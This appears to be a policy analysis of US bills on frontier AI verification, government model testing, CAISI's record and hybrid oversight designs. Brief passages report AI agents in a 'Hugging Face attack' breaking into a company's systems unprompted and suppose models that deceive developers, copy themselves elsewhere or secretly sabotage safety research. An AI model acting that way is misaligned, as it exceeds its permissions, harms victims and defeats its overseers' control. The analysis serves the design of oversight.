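The most detailed bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), would leave these decisions to the Commerce Department. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it on 23 July. It would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, appointed by the Secretary, to license independent verification organizations. The bill does not mention CAISI, CISA or HHS. Specialists in a hazard would contribute mainly through expert panels on particular risks, which would advise the Under Secretary on granting and revoking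 licences.

A developer would have to hire a licensed verifier if it had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI over three years. The verifier would examine the whole company, including models used only internally, and report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, at least every six months. The developer would have 14 days to explain what it will fix, and the verifier would have seven more days to judge whether those fixes are enough. The developer's full response would be due 30 days after it received the report. The Under Secretary could also order an extra assessment to reproduce a finding, and this assessment would be close to a back-check.

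The verifier would judge whether the developer's precautions are good enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. That is a political judgment, and under the bill a private company that the developer chooses and pays would make it first.

Neither a verifier nor a court could block a release on its own initiative. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend the model for up to 45 days and, after a formal finding, for renewable periods of up to 90 days. The federal district court in Washington could enforce the Secretary's orders and strike down an unreasonable final order. Until there was a final order, courts could review the first, provisional suspension only on constitutional grounds, so a developer could lose 45 days of sales before a judge examined the reasons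 for it.

The FRONTIER Act would also make this procedure the only way for any part of the government, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. CISA and HHS could still warn the Secretary, but they could not stop a release for that reason themselves. Giving sector regulators the power to block dangerous models would therefore require changing the bill.

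*Check Before Launch*, a memo by Sexton (2026) for the think tank Third Way, identifies another gap in the bill, which does not require anyone to decide before a model's release whether to block it. The verifier works continuously and might notice a danger during training, but a developer could release a model between two reports without waiting for a verdict.

The system would also start slowly, and compulsory assessments might not begin until at least 18 months after the bill became law. The Under Secretary would have 180 days to write the rules, and existing developers would have up to a year to hire a verifier after the first suitable one got its licence.

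### The Great American AI Act draft

Obernolte and Trahan had published a broader discussion draft in June. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Trahan's office, the draft would establish CAISI in law, have it license the verifiers, and let it charge both them and large developers fees. CAISI would also evaluate models itself, which would keep its staff in practice. But it would then be supervising private testers while doing similar work, a conflict of interest like the one GAO found in the Select Agent Program.

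The draft would cover more developers than the FRONTIER Act because its main duties start at $500 million in revenue. The Energy Department and NIST would run shared facilities where national laboratories and companies could test AI systems. HHS has no role in the verification scheme.

Courts would have a larger role under the draft than under the later bill. If a verifier found a product too dangerous to release, a state or federal attorney general could ask a court to block it, according to Gillian Hadfield, who helped develop the idea of independent verification organizations (*The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, Washington Examiner, 2026). The White House would find it harder to influence a judge than a cabinet secretary, but a judge would probably take longer to decide and would need experts to explain the tests. The decision to bring a case would still rest with an attorney general,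 who is elected or politically appointed.

### The American AI Security Act

A bill from Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, would have the government test AI models itself. MeriTalk reports that the Commerce Department would write the rules and the NSA would review each covered model before its first release and again after any substantial modification. The NSA would assess whether the model could help with serious cyberattacks or with chemical, biological and radiological weapons. It would have 30 days to complete each review and could take 30 more.

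With 60 days, the NSA could finish the repair and retest in the example above without cutting the first round of tests short. It would also see the jailbreak and the biological results together. But the NSA's expertise is in communications and computer networks, so it would have to borrow biologists from the health agencies or the national laboratories.

A developer would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before releasing a model. But if the government missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway. An understaffed NSA could therefore approve models by default, and the public might never learn which ones the agency had not finished testing.

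### Where the bills stand

Congress had passed none of these bills by the end of November 2026. The FRONTIER Act was still in the House Energy and Commerce Committee in September (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). A co-sponsor, Representative Suhas Subramanyam, had pressed for the committee to take it up that month and, after the Hugging Face attack, to add rules on containing models (Kelley, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, 2026). None of the 11 AI bills that cleared committee that summer had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

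As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new duties on developers in areas such as audits and incident reports. On 19 November Trahan released a summary of a revised version that would keep state laws that protect people better than the federal law does. The full text was still unpublished ten days later, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

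Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that the earlier draft had little chance in this Congress because most Democrats thought it would override too many state laws. Those who wrote the draft have tried to pass parts of it separately. The American AI Security Act, introduced on 10 November, is with the House committees on Energy and Commerce and on Intelligence.

Any bill not passed before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its supporters will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will control both chambers of the next Congress. In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), Crowell & Moring expects them to press for frontier model safety legislation but considers its scope and timing uncertain with a Republican in the White House.

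Sector delegation would face an extra obstacle in Congress. Different House committees oversee CISA and HHS, so a bill that splits the work between them needs more committee leaders to agree than a bill that gives it to one department. Some incoming leaders are already lobbying against a special panel on AI to protect their own jurisdictions, according to a Semafor report cited in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

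### Capacity, clearances and missing tests

Gottheimer objects that outside testers lack the capacity and clearances to replace a government review. He is right about clearances when a test uses secret attack methods. But the government has hardly more capacity, since even the NSA would be new to reviewing every covered model for four kinds of weapon.

Hadfield argues for licensing private verifiers for a different reason. She says the government should not simply fund CAISI to run the tests "[b]ecause the tests don't exist yet." Evaluators can learn a great deal by red-teaming a model, but they cannot say when they have tested it enough to call it safe. Someone must invent better tests and keep reinventing them as models improve. She expects a licensed industry to attract the investment and talent to do this.

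Hadfield's argument is a persuasive case for paying several teams to develop tests, but a weaker one for letting them compete for developers' business. If nobody knows what a good test looks like, a developer can hire a verifier whose test is weak, and the agency will struggle to prove it. The government could get much of the inventiveness she wants through grants and contracts, and then license the methods that find dangers other methods miss.

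Gottheimer and Hadfield could both be right, but about different tests. Officials with security clearances could run the few tests that require classified information, while private evaluators develop and run the rest. Sector delegation already allows this division, and the NSA bill could allow it if the agency hired contractors.

### CAISI's record

CAISI's record is the best evidence on how a central testing office works in the United States. Transformer puts CAISI's 2026 funding at about $15 million: $10 million from Congress and half of a two-year, $10 million loan from a government technology fund. The UK's AI Security Institute has almost six times as much money and more than three times as many staff. The system cards for GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable mention several vulnerabilities that the UK institute found and none that CAISI found.

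The government made little use of CAISI's work in its most important decisions about models in 2026. Lack of skill is probably not the main reason. CAISI is widely thought to have some of the best technical staff in Washington, including Paul Christiano, who once led work on aligning language models at OpenAI. It may also have found problems that the companies did not publish.

On 12 June, the government issued an export control directive that effectively suspended Anthropic's Fable 5 worldwide. According to Sexton, it acted after another company found a jailbreak and told officials who had not taken part in earlier evaluations. CAISI seems to have tested the model days before, and its head, Chris Fall, reportedly received a briefing on the model's abilities, but Transformer reports that the tests seem to have had little influence. The Commerce Department issued the order, but White House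 officials, the Treasury Secretary and several business leaders tried to shape the decision. The government later lifted the restrictions without explaining why.

CAISI also played only a minor role when the administration delayed and then approved OpenAI's GPT-5.6. In April, the White House had removed CAISI's new director, former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days in the job.

CAISI's lack of legal authority may contribute to this weak influence, but an office can evidently matter without legal powers if the people in charge want its advice. The British institute has no direct regulatory powers either, yet it appears to have more influence across its government. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI. The people in charge in Washington often did not want CAISI's advice.

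The record therefore supports giving a testing office more money and secure legal status, but it does not show that several agencies would do better than one. CISA and HHS answer to the same president, who has also dismissed a director of CDC. If they had supervised the evaluation of Fable, the White House could have ignored their evaluators too.

The bill that the House science committee advanced in June would give CAISI some protection by writing it into law. But budget rules limited CAISI's funding to $20 million a year, and nobody would have to act on its findings. The bill also calls for a study of whether CAISI should leave NIST. Some lawmakers have discussed moving it to the Energy, War or State Department, because the Commerce Department's mission of promoting economic growth can conflict with holding back a product.

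### Comparing the designs

The table compares the two main bills with a scheme in which either CISA or HHS could hold up a release.

| | Sector delegation | FRONTIER Act | American AI Security Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expertise | Strong on the hazards, weaker on AI testing | Depends on the verifiers and expert panels | Strong on cyberattacks, weaker on biology |
| Speed | 30 days is tight, and either agency can cause a delay | No wait before release, and quick emergency orders | 30 to 60 days |
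| Cost to the government | Two supervising staffs | One supervising staff | Staff and facilities for every review |
| Accountability | Clear for each hazard, unclear between them | Clear, since the Secretary signs every order | One agency, with much of its work secret |
| Access to secrets | Some through CISA, more with the NSA's help | Verifiers would need clearances | Very good |
| Protection from political pressure | Weak without published reasons and court review | Written findings, but delayed court review | Weak if results stay secret |

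Two supervising agencies would compete for the few people in government who understand elicitation, which means getting a model to show its full capabilities. Virologists and network defenders already work in different agencies, but both agencies would also need elicitation specialists. Splitting CAISI's testers between CISA and HHS could leave both teams too small to notice their own mistakes.

Accountability is simplest under the FRONTIER Act, where the Secretary of Commerce would have to sign an order and later explain it. However, the bill would protect licensed verifiers from almost every lawsuit over a catastrophe. People could sue only over death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct, and would need clear and convincing evidence. The main risk for a careless verifier would be losing its licence.

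Having several agencies does not protect against political pressure if either agency can block a release, because the White House would not have to influence all of them. It would need only one cooperative agency to punish a disfavoured developer, so splitting the decision could even make political blocking easier. To release a dangerous model, it would need to overrule only the agency that objected.

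Rules about reasons and evidence would provide better protection. Officials would find it harder to treat two similar models differently if the agency had to publish its threshold and give written reasons to a court. Sexton considers OpenAI's GPT-5.5 similar in capability to Fable 5, but GPT-5.5 faced no order like the one for Fable 5. The evaluator's original report should also go to an office where the White House cannot quietly edit it, such as the agency's inspector general.

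### Risks that no sector owns

A scheme built around cybersecurity and biological risk leaves out other dangers. The government has obvious experts on chemical, nuclear and radiological weapons, including the Energy Department for nuclear weapons. It is much less clear which agency should test whether a model might act outside human control, for example by deceiving its developer or copying itself to another computer.

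The Hugging Face attack shows the difficulty of dividing supervision by sector. AI agents broke into a company's systems, so the damage clearly concerned CISA, but it happened because the agents did something nobody had asked them to do. A cyber evaluator would have measured how well they could break in and could easily have missed why they chose to. A model that secretly sabotaged its developer's safety research might never touch an outside network, and CISA might never hear of it.

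The FRONTIER Act covers loss of control better than sector delegation does. Its definition of catastrophic risk includes a model that evades the control of its developer or user, and developers would have to report a loss of control within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it had happened. Verifiers would also see the models that companies use only internally, where loss of control may appear first.

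Another bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would give the job to the Department of Homeland Security. Companies would have to keep the ability to shut down their most powerful systems, and the department could order a slowdown or shutdown after an incident. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), it applies to incidents outside structured testing and to systems that companies offer to others. The bill might therefore not cover the attack that prompted it, which began during an internal test of an unreleased model.

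The power to order a shutdown is useful only after someone has noticed a problem. Finding problems early requires people who can watch training and internal use, as the embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI are supposed to do. One evaluator per company would suit this work better than one per hazard, because the same hidden tendency in a model could lead to a cyberattack, a theft or a false safety report.

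### A central office with sector judges

In a hybrid design, a central office would handle the work common to every test: receiving the model, arranging access, setting rules for containment and records, and passing findings between evaluators. The sector agencies, CISA and HHS, would choose the thresholds in their fields and decide what the results mean. The central office would also be responsible for any risk that no other agency is better suited to handle, including loss of control.

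The government already has the beginnings of a joint team in the TRAINS (Testing Risks of AI for National Security) Taskforce, which the Commerce Department launched in November 2024, led by its testing office. The first members included the Defense Department, the NSA, the Energy Department and its laboratories, CISA and NIH. They were to share experts and equipment, develop new tests and assess risks together. A joint team can spot a jailbreak that works in two fields, which separate teams might miss. But the taskforce has no power to require testing or stop a release, and a member agency under budget pressure can easily recall the experts it has lent.

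The Federation of American Scientists' *An Early Warning System for AI-Powered Threats to National Security* proposes requiring developers to report dangerous capabilities to a clearing house at the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export control office. The clearing house would pass each report to a working group led by an agency with expertise in the hazard. In the federation's example, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency confirms that a model can find flaws in old industrial software, then arranges for infrastructure companies to use the model to find and fix them.

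The plan includes a separate working group on autonomy and loss of control. The AI Safety Institute, which later became CAISI, would temporarily lead on any danger that no other body was responsible for. The president and the National Security Council would coordinate the response to threats that could kill hundreds or thousands of people.

The federation estimates that the clearing house would need $8 million a year to handle between 100 and 1,000 reports, or $8,000 to $80,000 a report. That would pay for sorting and forwarding the reports, but the agencies would need separate funding to check the findings. The plan also relied on President Biden's now-rescinded order on AI testing, which required some developers to report to the bureau. Congress would have to restore that requirement.

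An early-warning system only passes findings to agencies, so it cannot replace licensing or a power to delay a release, but it could be added to either a sector scheme or the FRONTIER Act. Congress could also put CISA and HHS officials on the bill's expert panels and require the Secretary to get their written opinion before issuing or refusing an emergency order. Both agencies would then have a formal say over the hazards they cover without each running a separate licensing system.

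CAISI is the natural choice for the central office because it already has agreements with developers and the most experience testing their models. Its first task would be to shorten reviews like the 30-day one above. If the cyber evaluator found the jailbreak on day 8 and the office told HHS and the developer at once, the developer could start repairs on day 9 instead of day 17. The evaluators would then have nine working days to retest the new filter instead of three.
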